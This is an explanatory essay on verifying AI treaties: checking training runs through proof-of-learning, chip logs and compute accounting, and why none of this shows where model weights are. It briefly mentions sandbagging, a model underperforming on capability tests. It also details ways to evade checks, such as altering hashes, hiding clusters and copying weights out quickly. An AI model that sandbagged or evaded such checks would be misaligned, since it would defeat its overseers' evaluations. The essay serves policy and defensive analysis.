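# Verifying How an AI Model Was Made and Verifying Where Its Weights Are

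## Claims about how a model was made and claims about where it is

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), an early study that dealt mostly with military drones, follows United Nations bodies in defining verification as collecting, collating and analysing information to judge whether a party is complying with its obligations. An agreement about AI could limit how the parties produce models, for instance by capping the size of training runs. It could also limit where finished models are kept and how many copies exist. Inspectors check limits on production against a record of what happened, and limits on copies against what exists now and where. An inspector who has watched a model being made may still not know where it is, because anyone with access to the finished model can easily copy it without changing the original.

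### Weights, training and an example

A current AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters. A fairly short program combines them with an input, such as a question, to produce an output. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Training sets the weights, which start out random. Chips run the model on a batch of examples, measure how far its outputs are from the right ones, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this with new batches for weeks or months. Hardware fails during runs of that length, so developers periodically save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, to restart from. A late checkpoint is already a usable model, so usable copies exist before training ends.

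Take a hypothetical model with one trillion weights at one byte each, so that the whole file comes to one terabyte (1 TB), which fits on a portable drive. Its developer trains it on 50,000 AI chips for 90 days. Each chip can do $10^{15}$ operations (single multiplications or additions) a second, and in practice reaches 40% of that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. The total is

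$50{,}000 \times 90 \times 86{,}400 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{26}$ operations,

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Running the finished model takes far less. If each chip has room for 100 gigabytes in its memory, ten chips hold the weights, and a few more give them space to work.

### Provers, verifiers and declarations

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the two parties to a check the Prover and the Verifier. The prover tries to demonstrate that it is complying, and the verifier examines all the available information and draws its own conclusions. In some agreements every country plays both roles. A verifier can learn some things without the prover's help, using satellite pictures or spies, but these show the broad outlines, such as new data centres and power lines. Harack and colleagues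 think such methods are of limited use for learning what computations another country runs.

Cooperative checks therefore need something from the prover, and they naturally start with a declaration, which is the prover's report on its own activities or holdings. For the example model, the declaration might list one training run of $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ operations on 50,000 identified chips from 1 January to 31 March. It might also list the one file of weights that the run produced, with copies at sites A and B.

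No prover will want to hand over the weights file. Governments also fear that the openness they need to show compliance will make them less secure, and Harack and colleagues regard this trade-off as the central political problem for some agreements. Hashes avoid part of this problem. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint (64 characters for SHA-256, a common function). The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash or to find a second file that matches it. The prover can therefore publish the hash on the day training ends and keep the weights secret. If an inspector later runs the function on a file at site A and gets the published hash, that file is the one in the declaration. However, every exact copy has the same hash, so a match is no evidence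 of how many copies exist.

### Process, property and state claims

A process claim is a claim about events. For example, a treaty might include the clause "No party shall carry out a training run above $10^{26}$ operations without notice." Whether a party has complied depends on what its chips did over some period, and the answer never changes afterwards. The example run used $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ operations, so its developer owed notice, regardless of what anyone later does with the weights.

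A property claim concerns what a given model is or can do, whatever its history and wherever it is. The sample clause here is "The model passed test Y", where Y might measure whether the model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon. This clause combines a process claim, that testers ran Y on a certain day, with a property claim, that this particular file of weights passes Y. Anybody who has the file can check the property claim by running the test again, and every exact copy shares the property. Property claims can still be hard to verify. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, judged the techniques for looking inside models too weak to verify their inner workings reliably to other parties. Verifiers are left with tests of behaviour, where a model might perform below its real ability. Harack and colleagues count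 this problem, known as sandbagging, among the open-ended challenges.

A state claim is a claim about how things stand at a given time ("state" here means a state of affairs, not a country). An example is the clause "The party holds the weights only at sites A and B." This is a location claim, a claim that copies of given weights are at the named places and nowhere else. A location claim that is true now can be false an hour later.

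Location claims about weights are easy to confuse with location claims about chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thought the location of computing hardware could be verified now or soon, and a claim about that location is also a state claim. But the Board favored monitoring chips partly because they are physical objects whose movement others can restrict, "unlike data and algorithms, which are easily copied and shared". Weights are also easily copied and shared, so knowing where all the chips are narrows down where someone could run the model at full speed but doesn't show where the file is.

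### Showing that there is nothing else

The location clause is hard to verify mainly because of the word "only". The prover can show that there is a copy at site A by producing the file and letting its hash be checked, but it can produce nothing to show that there is no copy anywhere else. The verifier would have to search every place that could hold a terabyte of data. Harack and colleagues list the "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims among the challenges of AI verification, and the asymmetry is severe here because one hidden copy would refute the claim no matter how many empty drives the verifier had checked. This hurts honest parties most, since a country with no secret copy has no evidence it can produce to prove it.

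The training clause is also negative. "No run above $10^{26}$ operations without notice" covers undeclared activity as well as declared activity, so negativity alone can't explain why location is harder to verify. The difference is the size of what the verifier is looking for. Repeating the example run in secret would take 50,000 chips for 90 days, 5,000 chips for about two and a half years, or 500 chips for almost 25 years. Chips in such numbers fill buildings and draw a great deal of power, and they come from few manufacturers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. A verifier who can find the large clusters has covered most of the places where such a run could happen.

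Harack and colleagues are deliberately more pessimistic than this. They assume that developers will be able to spread a run over several distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, so verifiers must cover small sites too. They also assume that better algorithms may quickly get more capability out of the same number of operations. Both assumptions enlarge the search, perhaps by a lot. Verifiers would still be looking for thousands of chips, whereas someone looking for a spare copy of the weights has to find a single drive.

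Negative claims become manageable when the parties can shrink the space to search. Mittelsteadt proposed a way to show that no AI controls the weapons on a drone. Inspectors would open only the part that fires the weapon and trace where its instructions come from. The rest of the system would stay mostly closed, and inspectors would treat it as if it contained AI. They would then need to verify only that no instructions reach the firing part from anywhere they cannot see. This avoids reading all of the drone's software, which is usually thought necessary because any unread part could hide an AI program, but which armed forces are unlikely to allow. The equivalent for weights would be to guard every way out of the places where the copies are, which only works if the verifier knew where all the copies were when the guarding began.

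### One day and every day

The claim that a model's weights were only at A and B on 1 June needs different evidence from the claim that they were only there from 1 June to 31 December, because even a perfect search of the whole world on 1 June would give no assurance about 2 June. Mittelsteadt distinguishes inspections, which establish that a system complies at the time of the inspection, from what he calls sustained verification, which is meant to establish that it continues to comply. To do this, he suggested hashing the approved software, so that later inspectors have a record to compare against, and fitting a monitor for the radiation that a system gives off as it runs code.

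How much this matters depends on how fast a party can break the rule. Mittelsteadt borrows a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense, that effective verification should detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. An undeclared training run of the example's size lasts 90 days, so an inspector who visits the data centre once a month has two or three chances to catch it under way. Copying the finished model's terabyte of weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes about 13 minutes. No realistic schedule of visits would catch that, and if a search finds the copy a year later, its holder may have been running the model all along. A clause about location, unlike one about training, can therefore hardly tolerate gaps between inspections unless something else covers them.

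### Correct declarations and complete ones

Nuclear inspectors call a declaration correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it omits nothing that belongs in it. A declaration that lists half the operations a run used is incorrect, and one that leaves out a second run or a third copy of the weights is incomplete. To check correctness, an inspector compares each declared item with what it describes, for example by visiting site A and hashing the file. To check completeness, she has to look beyond the declared items and see whether everything she finds was declared. Completeness is again the negative claim, that there is nothing further to declare.

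A verifier can check claims about training against the amount of computation the prover's chips could have done. Suppose that the prover has 60,000 chips, all known to the verifier, and that its declared run accounts for 50,000 of them. The other 10,000, even at full speed without idling, could have done at most $7.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations in the same 90 days, which is less than the $10^{26}$ in the sample clause. The verifier can therefore rule out a second notifiable run on those chips in that period without knowing what they were doing, though it can't rule out a run on chips it doesn't know about. There is no similar limit for copies of the weights, because accounting for two copies doesn't restrict how many others could exist.

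### Talks without a verification scheme

Experts disagree about how much of this could be done in practice. Harack and colleagues concluded that rules on data-centre computations cannot be verified today but would be verifiable after about five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found much wider disagreement among experts about building checks into chips for use between countries. Optimists said it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while pessimists thought it was impossible.

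The United States and China, the two countries that such an agreement would most need, have begun to talk. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". That aim concerns who has copies, and only a state claim could express whether the parties have met it. The first session took place in the United States in September, and according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US–China AI dialogue begins") the delegations agreed to create a channel for reporting major AI incidents and to meet again before the end of the year. UDN gave 27 November as the date of the next round, but it is unclear whether it went ahead.

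The agenda is modest. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described plans to share testing methods and set up the alert channel. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect talks on comprehensive governance. One of them, the China analyst Paul Triolo, pointed out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, neither government could vouch that its own reports were complete.

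Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Bessent, they agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is a negative process claim. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US administration's term for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

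VOA also reported a call for something stricter. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay in November warning that humanity could lose control of AI, and the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. A pause is a rule about process because it restricts what developers do from now on. By itself, it would not affect existing copies of models. Trump says that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

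## How a training run is verified

Suppose the developer of the example model gives notice of its run, as the training clause requires. The verifier wants to know whether the run took place as declared, and whether the same developer carried out any other large run. Checking the first point by repeating the whole run and comparing the weights would take another 50,000 chips for 90 days. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government that audited this way would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. Even then, the weights wouldn't match, because small hardware irregularities make two runs of the same program drift apart.

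Practical schemes check samples instead, building on a method that Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Proof-of-Learning*. The data processed between two checkpoints largely determine how the weights change. If the developer keeps its checkpoints and a record of which data it used in which order, a verifier can pick any two neighbouring checkpoints, load the first, rerun the training steps between them and check whether the result matches the second. The developer has to keep more records but can train as it normally would.

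Jia and colleagues designed their method for ownership disputes and for developers who outsource training to computers they don't control. In both cases, a cheat wants credit for work without doing it, so the method only had to make forging a record take at least as much work as real training. A government hiding a forbidden run may be willing to do more work than that. Researchers have since shown that forged records could pass the original check, and later proposals try to prevent this.

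### The declaration

War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, a commentary from August 2026, describes an agreement much like the sample clause. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and neither could carry out such a run without monitoring. Advance notice can also commit a developer to a training plan before anyone knows what weights it will produce. Before training starts, the developer of the example model would list the serial numbers of its 50,000 chips and settle its training code, its settings and the order of its data. It would also choose a seed, a short number from which a standard program generates the random starting weights. It would keep the sensitive parts of the plan secret but hand over their hashes, so that any later change could be detected.

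During the run, the developer saves checkpoints and hashes those as well. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calls the plan and checkpoints together a training transcript. Choi and colleagues set two conditions for accepting a transcript as proof of which data went into a model. The checkpoints must follow from the declared data, and the developer must be unable to find different data that would lead, by legitimate training, to the same final weights. Re-running samples of the training tests the first condition. The advance commitment is meant to stop the developer from searching afterwards for a different training history that fits the final weights.

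This scheme is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from the results of its own attempts. Some of the data therefore don't exist when the run begins, and Shavit saw no obvious way to extend advance commitment to this kind of training.

### Logs from the chips

Even an accurate transcript may not show what the chips in the data centre were doing, so Shavit proposed that the chips keep their own record. Their firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, would pause each chip at random moments (once every ten days on average, in his calculations) and copy the weights in its memory. The developer would store the copy. The firmware would compute a hash of the copy and either keep the hash in memory that nothing else can write to or send it, signed, to a server that the verifier trusts. The model in his example needs at least ten chips to hold its weights,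 so each copy contains only part of the model. Even a part has so many possible values that an unrelated run would almost never produce the same one.

Later an inspector picks chips at random from a register, checks their serial numbers, reads the hashes and looks for signs of tampering. The developer must produce the copy for each hash and a transcript showing how it was trained. The copy must match its hash exactly, but the weights obtained by re-running the transcript only have to be close to the copy, because re-running is inexact. If no declared run could have produced a copy, that is evidence of an undeclared run. Shavit would also treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as auditors do.

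One chip with an incriminating log is enough, so the inspector doesn't need to see many. Only operations past the legal limit leave incriminating copies, because until then the developer could still have stopped. In one of Shavit's cases, an owner of 100,000 chips spreads $1.27 \times 10^{26}$ such operations over a year, and inspecting about 60 chips a year gives a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. The example run goes only about $0.6 \times 10^{26}$ past the limit, and the same formula gives about 140 chips. For a model the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, the number of chips rises to 24,300, almost a quarter of the owner's stock.

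Shavit also estimated that catching a run of $10^{25}$ operations anywhere among ten million chips worldwide would require inspecting roughly 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

These numbers hold only if every chip keeps logs and nobody falsifies them. An owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections, so Shavit wants inspectors to look for physical damage rather than rely on remote reports. He also found no straightforward way for firmware to detect whether a chip is training a model or doing something else, such as simulating the climate. Until someone finds one, owners would have to keep some chips out of the scheme, and the guarantee would cover only the chips they let the verifier monitor, which is a large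 concession in an agreement between rivals.

### Repeating parts of the run

Re-running any part of the training requires the developer's data, code and weights. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier can see all of these and will keep them secret, but no one could be expected to believe that a rival government would do so. Shavit suggests using a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both parties trust and that has no outside connection. The developer loads the transcript onto the cluster, which checks that it matches the hashes in the declaration, re-runs the segments the verifier has picked, and outputs only the verdict.

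The cluster needs a measure of how close is close enough. Choi and colleagues adopt one from the work that followed *Proof-of-Learning*:

$\text{error} = \dfrac{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\right)}$

Here $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the declared checkpoints at the start and end of segment $i$, $\hat{W}_i$ is the set of weights the re-run produces, and the double bars stand for distance. The formula divides the distance between the re-run's weights and the declared end checkpoint by the distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved about 10 units and the re-run ends 0.2 units from the declared checkpoint, the error is about 2%. The verifier accepts a segment whose error is below some tolerance. Hardware noise will make honest developers fail if the tolerance is tight, but loosening it leaves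 room for segments that are slightly false.

How many segments must the cluster re-run? Suppose that a fraction $f$ of them is false and the verifier checks $k$ at random. Each check has a probability of $1-f$ of landing on a true segment, so the probability of finding at least one false segment is

$1 - (1-f)^k$.

With $f$ = 1% and $k$ = 300, the chance of detection is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. The total number of segments hardly matters as long as it is large. For 95% confidence the verifier needs roughly $3/f$ checks, which is 30 if a tenth of the segments are false and 3,000 if one in a thousand is. If only one segment among 10,000 is false, 300 checks will miss it about 97% of the time. Choi and colleagues say that any practical check will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points, so they aim to catch developers who falsify a substantial share.

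The formula holds only if the verifier picks the segments after the developer has committed to the transcript, and if a re-run always detects a false segment. If re-runs detect only half of the false segments, the effective $f$ falls to 0.5%, and 300 checks have a 78% chance of detecting at least one.

Cutting the example run into 10,000 segments makes each about 13 minutes long. Re-running 300 of them takes 3% of the original computation, which would occupy a trusted cluster of 1,500 chips for 90 days. If the run were cut into 100,000 segments instead, 150 chips could re-run 300 of them in the same time, but the developer would have to store 100,000 checkpoints of at least a terabyte each.

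Because re-running training takes so much computation, Choi and colleagues looked for a test light enough to apply to every segment. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than comparable text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training goes on. They measured the advantage as the model's average error on unseen text minus its error on the text in question. In training runs of GPT-2 and of Pythia, a family of small research models, the advantage was largest on average at the checkpoint right after the model had seen the text. If the advantage for a segment's declared data doesn't jump at the end of that segment, the developer probably didn't train on the data during that segment.

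The size of the jump also gives a rough upper limit on how much of the declared data the developer skipped. The verifier finds a threshold that 10% of unseen texts have jumps below. If the developer had skipped everything in the segment, about 10% of the declared texts would fall below the threshold too. If only 2% do, the developer skipped at most about a fifth of the declared texts.

All this adds as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original run. Choi and colleagues describe their methods as "not provably robust". Their tests caught every kind of forgery in the earlier literature, but might not catch one by a government that knows the tests and has months to prepare. Their experiments also used models with only up to about a billion weights, a thousandth of the example model's, although the memorisation effect did get clearer with size. It helps the verifier that the developer has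 to commit to a transcript without knowing which tests will be used. Shavit suggests that verifiers keep some tests secret, much as the IAEA doesn't disclose all its methods.

No calculation can determine how much certainty is enough. Raising the detection probability from 95% to 99% takes 459 checks instead of 300, and somebody has to decide whether that is worth the added cost and intrusion. War on the Rocks describes the early 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to tolerate, rather than figures from seismologists, and each extra inspection was also an opportunity to spy.

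If the logs match the transcript and the sampled segments pass, the verifier can state that the declared code and data, run on the declared chips between the declared dates, produced the weights with the given hash. This conclusion is only as certain as the sampling and the tolerance allow. The verifier can then calculate how many operations the run used, and the trusted cluster can examine the data or test the model without releasing either. The conclusion covers only one run and one file, so the verifier still has to find out what else the party's chips were doing.

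### Compute accounting

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which the verifier can compare the confirmed uses of known chips with their total capacity. A data centre's operator shows what its chips were used for, partly by having samples of the work re-run. Electricity would be harder to account for because it has many other uses.

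The earlier calculation for a prover with 60,000 chips assumed that the declared run kept 50,000 of them fully occupied. At peak speed, those chips could have done $3.9 \times 10^{26}$ operations in 90 days, but the declared run used only $1.6 \times 10^{26}$. The difference is more than twice the limit in the sample clause. Most of it is idle time, but the verifier can't rely on the prover's claim alone to establish that.

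Honest declarations can also be inaccurate. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, and the *Mechanisms* report gives the example of an operator who declares a run of $10^{25}$ operations when the chips did $1.5 \times 10^{25}$. A verifier who notices the extra operations has to decide whether they were repetition or a second job.

The verifier can estimate how efficiently the declared work could have run and compare this with how long it took and how much power it drew. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this estimate as an open research problem. Small errors in it matter because they can leave room for undeclared work. If the chips could have reached 50% of their top speed on the declared work instead of 40%, the prover had room for another $3.9 \times 10^{25}$ operations on the same chips. Adding the $7.8 \times 10^{25}$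 that the other 10,000 chips could have done at full speed gives $1.2 \times 10^{26}$, enough for a second notifiable run. The paper recommends a buffer against violations that add up in this way, for example by setting the threshold for each check at half of the overall one.

### Chips that nobody declared

These checks don't cover chips that the verifier doesn't know about. Shavit proposes an international register that tracks each chip from the factory onward. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, so monitors could count their output. Owners would record every transfer in the register, and if a chip went missing, its last holder would be responsible. The random inspections would also confirm that owners still have the chips registered to them.

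A register can't do much about chips sold before it begins. Shavit estimated in 2023 that there were hundreds of thousands of these, that many lacked the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find some of them. Manufacturers have sold many more since. The more chips are missing, the larger a training run can be without the system detecting it. A party with a few thousand hidden chips could repeat the example run in a few years, and neither the logs nor the accounts of its declared data centres would show anything unusual.

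### Four subgoals and six layers

A July 2025 RAND working paper by Baker and colleagues adapts a framework from the IAEA and divides verification into four subgoals. Two concern declared uses of chips. The verifier checks that these took place as declared (1.A) and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require (1.B). The other two concern undeclared uses. The verifier checks that known clusters did no other large-scale work (2.A) and that there are no hidden clusters (2.B). If all four subgoals are met, it follows that the prover has not broken the rules on a large scale.

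A cheat has to defeat only one of the four subgoals, and will presumably choose the easiest. If re-running segments catches false declarations 95% of the time and the search for hidden data centres succeeds 40% of the time, someone planning a forbidden run will build a hidden data centre and face a 40% risk of being caught. The 95% from the sampling formula therefore applies only to subgoal 1.A, and the agreement as a whole may catch cheats much less often.

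Baker and colleagues propose six layers to guard against failures. Each layer is a set of similar methods that, if fully developed, could achieve all four subgoals without the other layers.

| Layer | What it would do | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | The chip logs its activity and signs workload certificates, which state what it ran | The verifier may not trust the supplier; insecure chips may need replacing |
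| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data passing between chips and compare them with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Meters record quantities such as power, while a trusted cluster re-runs samples and checks that the work adds up | Nobody can yet predict the power use of a given job well enough |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a confidential channel | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
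| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | Other countries can't easily confirm the findings |

Shavit's firmware belongs to the first layer, and re-running in the style of *Proof-of-Learning* to the third. Extra layers help only if they fail for different reasons. Two layers that each catch 70% of violations catch 91% together if their failures are unrelated, but two that rely on the same compromised chip may be no better than one. Operators could add some versions of the taps and sensors to chips they already own, which is part of their appeal. The methods that rely on people could start soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats will be able to get around the layers on and around the chips until research advances substantially, and they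 note that their paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

Baker and colleagues' scheme covers only large-scale uses, meaning thousands of advanced chips for several months. The example run is well within this scope, but adapting a finished model with a little extra training usually isn't. The scheme also doesn't cover a rule that keeps all dangerous data out of training sets, since a developer could break it with a small amount of computing. Baker and colleagues see some advantage in this limit, because stricter checks would reach into small companies and people's own computers. They also admit that an advanced model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale.

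### What exists so far

Some parts of this already work. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute has run a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests, using a chip feature that lets parties run an agreed program on data they keep secret from each other. The pilot addresses subgoal 1.B, the properties of a model, but not the model's training history.

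In November 2026 Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* described a prototype that Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. FlashProve produces a mathematical proof that a specific model generated a given reply, so the verifier doesn't have to rely on sampling. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) takes about 17 seconds, but producing proofs takes around 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally. Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, formal protocol and working code all agree.

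FlashProve covers the use of a model, not its training. If a proof of training had the same relative overhead, proving the example run would occupy 3.6 million chips for 90 days. Nobody has shown that the overhead would be even that low. In 2023, Choi and colleagues considered such proofs impractically slow for training, so they used samples and heuristics instead.

Two companies are working on methods closer to the layers above, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (June 2026). Lucid Computing is writing software that would run in the protected part of an AI chip and give a yes-or-no answer on whether the chip is training or running a particular model. Amodo Design re-runs parts of a data centre's work and compares the outputs, so that outsiders can tell whether the centre is running an approved model or training a new one. Neither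 method can find a hidden data centre, and both need the inspected party's cooperation.

None of these projects checks a large training run from end to end. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by Chinese and Western authors, concludes that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert who used AI heavily for his research, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the technical tools "aren't ready to deploy today". He thinks a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would allow the data centres to turn back on.

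## Why a verified training run does not show where the weights are

Suppose all the tools for checking training worked perfectly. The verifier has re-run enough of the example run to trust the transcript, the chip logs match it, and no chips are missing from the register. On 31 March the developer publishes the hash of the finished weights and declares that the only copies are at sites A and B. The verifier now knows a lot about how the model was made, but has no evidence about whether there is a copy at site C.

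### Two worlds with the same record

Consider two possible worlds with the same history up to midnight on 31 March. In World 1, the only copies of the weights stay at sites A and B. In World 2, an engineer at site A copies the weights to a portable drive on 1 April and takes the drive to site C.

Let $R$ be the whole record of the training, including the plan, the checkpoints, the hashes, the chip logs and the results of any re-runs. A check is a procedure that takes the record and returns an answer, $C(R)$. The record is the same in both worlds, so the answer is too:

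$R_1 = R_2 \;\Rightarrow\; C(R_1) = C(R_2)$.

The declaration about sites A and B is true in World 1 and false in World 2, so whichever answer the check gives is wrong in one of the two worlds.

Random sampling doesn't get around this. The result of a random check can vary, but its probabilities depend only on the record, so they are equal in both worlds. If the check wrongly raises an alarm 5% of the time when there is no hidden copy, it will also raise one 5% of the time when there is. By Bayes' rule,

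$\text{odds of a copy after a pass} = \text{odds before} \times \dfrac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{copy})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{no copy})}$,

and the fraction is 1. A verifier who thought that there was a 20% chance of a hidden copy before the check should still think so afterwards. Re-running more segments would make a false transcript easier to catch, but the 20% would stay where it was.

A verified training run does not show where the weights are, because copying the weights leaves the original unchanged, leaves no trace in the training record, and can happen after the record closes.

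Copying a file of weights does not change it, so a verifier who goes beyond the record and examines the file at site A cannot tell from it whether anyone has made a copy. If every copy altered one weight in the original, the hash would no longer match the published one, and the verifier would know that someone had copied the file. Nuclear material is a little like that hypothetical file, since a kilogram that someone moves to site C is missing from site A.

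A training transcript lists data and checkpoints but not everyone who has read the weights, so copying the weights leaves it unchanged. To detect copying, somebody would have to add a log of every access. Baker and colleagues think that security features on chips, or taps on the network between them, might make this possible, for instance by keeping the weights encrypted so that only monitored chips can decrypt them. They doubt that their other verification layers would work here, because a small deployment could hide within the margin of error of power sensors and needs so few people that interviews and whistleblowers might miss it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly suggests that monitoring every running copy of a model would require strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre, and then close monitoring of that data centre.

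Weights can be copied for as long as someone can read them, so the access log has to continue after the training record closes on 31 March, and at that point it is no longer a record of training. A complete log up to that date would be enough to show where the weights are only if nobody could copy them afterwards. That would be true if the developer destroyed the weights that night, but then nobody could use the model.

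A hidden copy could still be found. In World 2, a spy, a talkative engineer or a stranger selling access to the model could expose the drive at site C, but that evidence would come from outside the training record. Shavit concedes this limit in his own scheme, writing that the weights from a forbidden run "may from then on be copied undetectably" and leaving the spread of dangerous models out of his scope.

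Verifying the training can make the weights harder to keep track of, because the developer has to store thousands of checkpoints so that the verifier can re-run any segment. The last few hundred are probably almost as capable as the finished model, so a thief could use any of them instead. The verifier's trusted cluster also has to load some of the checkpoints, so it needs guarding too.

### Ninety days to train, thirteen minutes to copy

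Copying the example model over a 10-gigabit link takes 13 minutes, which is the file size in bits divided by the link speed in bits per second: $8 \times 10^{12} / 10^{10} = 800$ seconds. Training the model took almost 10,000 times as long and needed 50,000 chips, while copying it needs only one cable.

The difference in cost is larger still. To estimate the cost of storing data, Baker and colleagues use prices of $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100, an AI chip roughly as fast as those in the example, and $90 for a 2 TB drive, which has room for two copies of the weights. At those prices, the run would cost about $216 million in chip time, nearly five million times the $45 needed to store one copy.

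Slower links would offer limited protection. At one megabit a second, which is slow even for a home connection, the weights would take about 93 days to copy out of the building. A thief could therefore still finish under a limit tight enough to make copying take as long as training, and someone who carried the weights out on a drive wouldn't need the link at all.

Baker and colleagues explain their focus on chips by comparing how specialised six inputs to AI development are and how much physical space each takes up. AI chips are specialised and take up a lot of space. Electricity also has a large footprint but has many other uses, and skilled staff are somewhere in the middle. Data and algorithms take up little space, which makes them hard to account for. The comparison doesn't include weights, but their place in it is fairly clear. They are very specialised, because a file of weights is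 useful for little except running or adapting the model, yet they take up no more room than a dataset.

Running a stolen copy also takes little equipment. The example model fits on about ten chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s, so a verifier who wanted to track the use of tens of AI chips would also have to make sure that nobody was secretly collecting 100 gaming cards. Shavit thinks exhaustive enforcement at this level would require surveilling people's personal computers, and he rejects it on ethical grounds.

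### What a matching hash proves

If the hashes match, an inspector learns that she has the declared file and that it existed by the day the developer published the hash, because nobody could have computed the hash without the file. This is close to the best evidence possible for checking that a declaration is correct.

A hash of the weights can't be used to count copies, since every exact copy has the same hash. By contrast, each chip has its own serial number, so a register of chips can reveal a missing chip or two chips with the same number. Adding a serial number to a weights file wouldn't help, since anyone who copied the file would copy the number too.

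A mismatch is even weaker evidence. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, shifts many of the weights slightly and gives the file a completely different hash. Compression also changes the hash. Storing each weight in four bits instead of eight cuts the example model to 500 gigabytes, and it may perform nearly as well as before. Someone who only wants to avoid a match can encrypt the file or change a single weight, which has no noticeable effect on the model. Searching every drive in a country for the published hash would therefore find only unaltered, unencrypted copies.

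The verifier could measure how close two sets of weights are, as the trusted cluster does when it re-runs a segment. This would expose a lightly fine-tuned copy whose owner had done nothing else to disguise it. But the owner can also reorder the units inside the model, which moves most of the numbers in the file without changing the model's behaviour. The verifier also has to find the copy and be able to read it before making any comparison.

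### A data trust and its missing check

The same difficulty came up in a plan unrelated to arms control. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposed a public trust that would collect training data from the internet and license it to AI companies for a share of their revenue. Companies that signed up would have to train only on the trust's data, and the trust would check this with Proof-of-Learning.

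A company could still pass the check, secretly train the model further on data it had collected itself, and offer the altered model to the public. Chan and colleagues suggest that the trust send the hash of the checked weights to the firm that rents computers to the company. If the company tried to run a file with a different hash, the firm would refuse and tell the trust.

This works only if the company rents from a firm that the trust can rely on, because a company with its own data centre could run whatever it liked. For that case, Chan and colleagues propose that the trust put secret, unusual questions to the public model and compare the probabilities it assigns to possible answers with those from the checked weights. Developers sometimes add noise or watermarks to their outputs to make copying harder, so they would have to tell the trust how they do it. The trust would also need access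 to the checked weights. If only the developer has them, Chan and colleagues see little the trust could do, and they list this as a limitation of their proposal.

The trust's question is fairly easy to answer. The trust knows which model it wants to examine, and the company offers that model openly, so anyone can send it questions. A verifier of the location clause has to worry about copies that nobody has admitted to. Even if the hash check worked, it would cover only one firm's computers, and the company could run a second model somewhere else.

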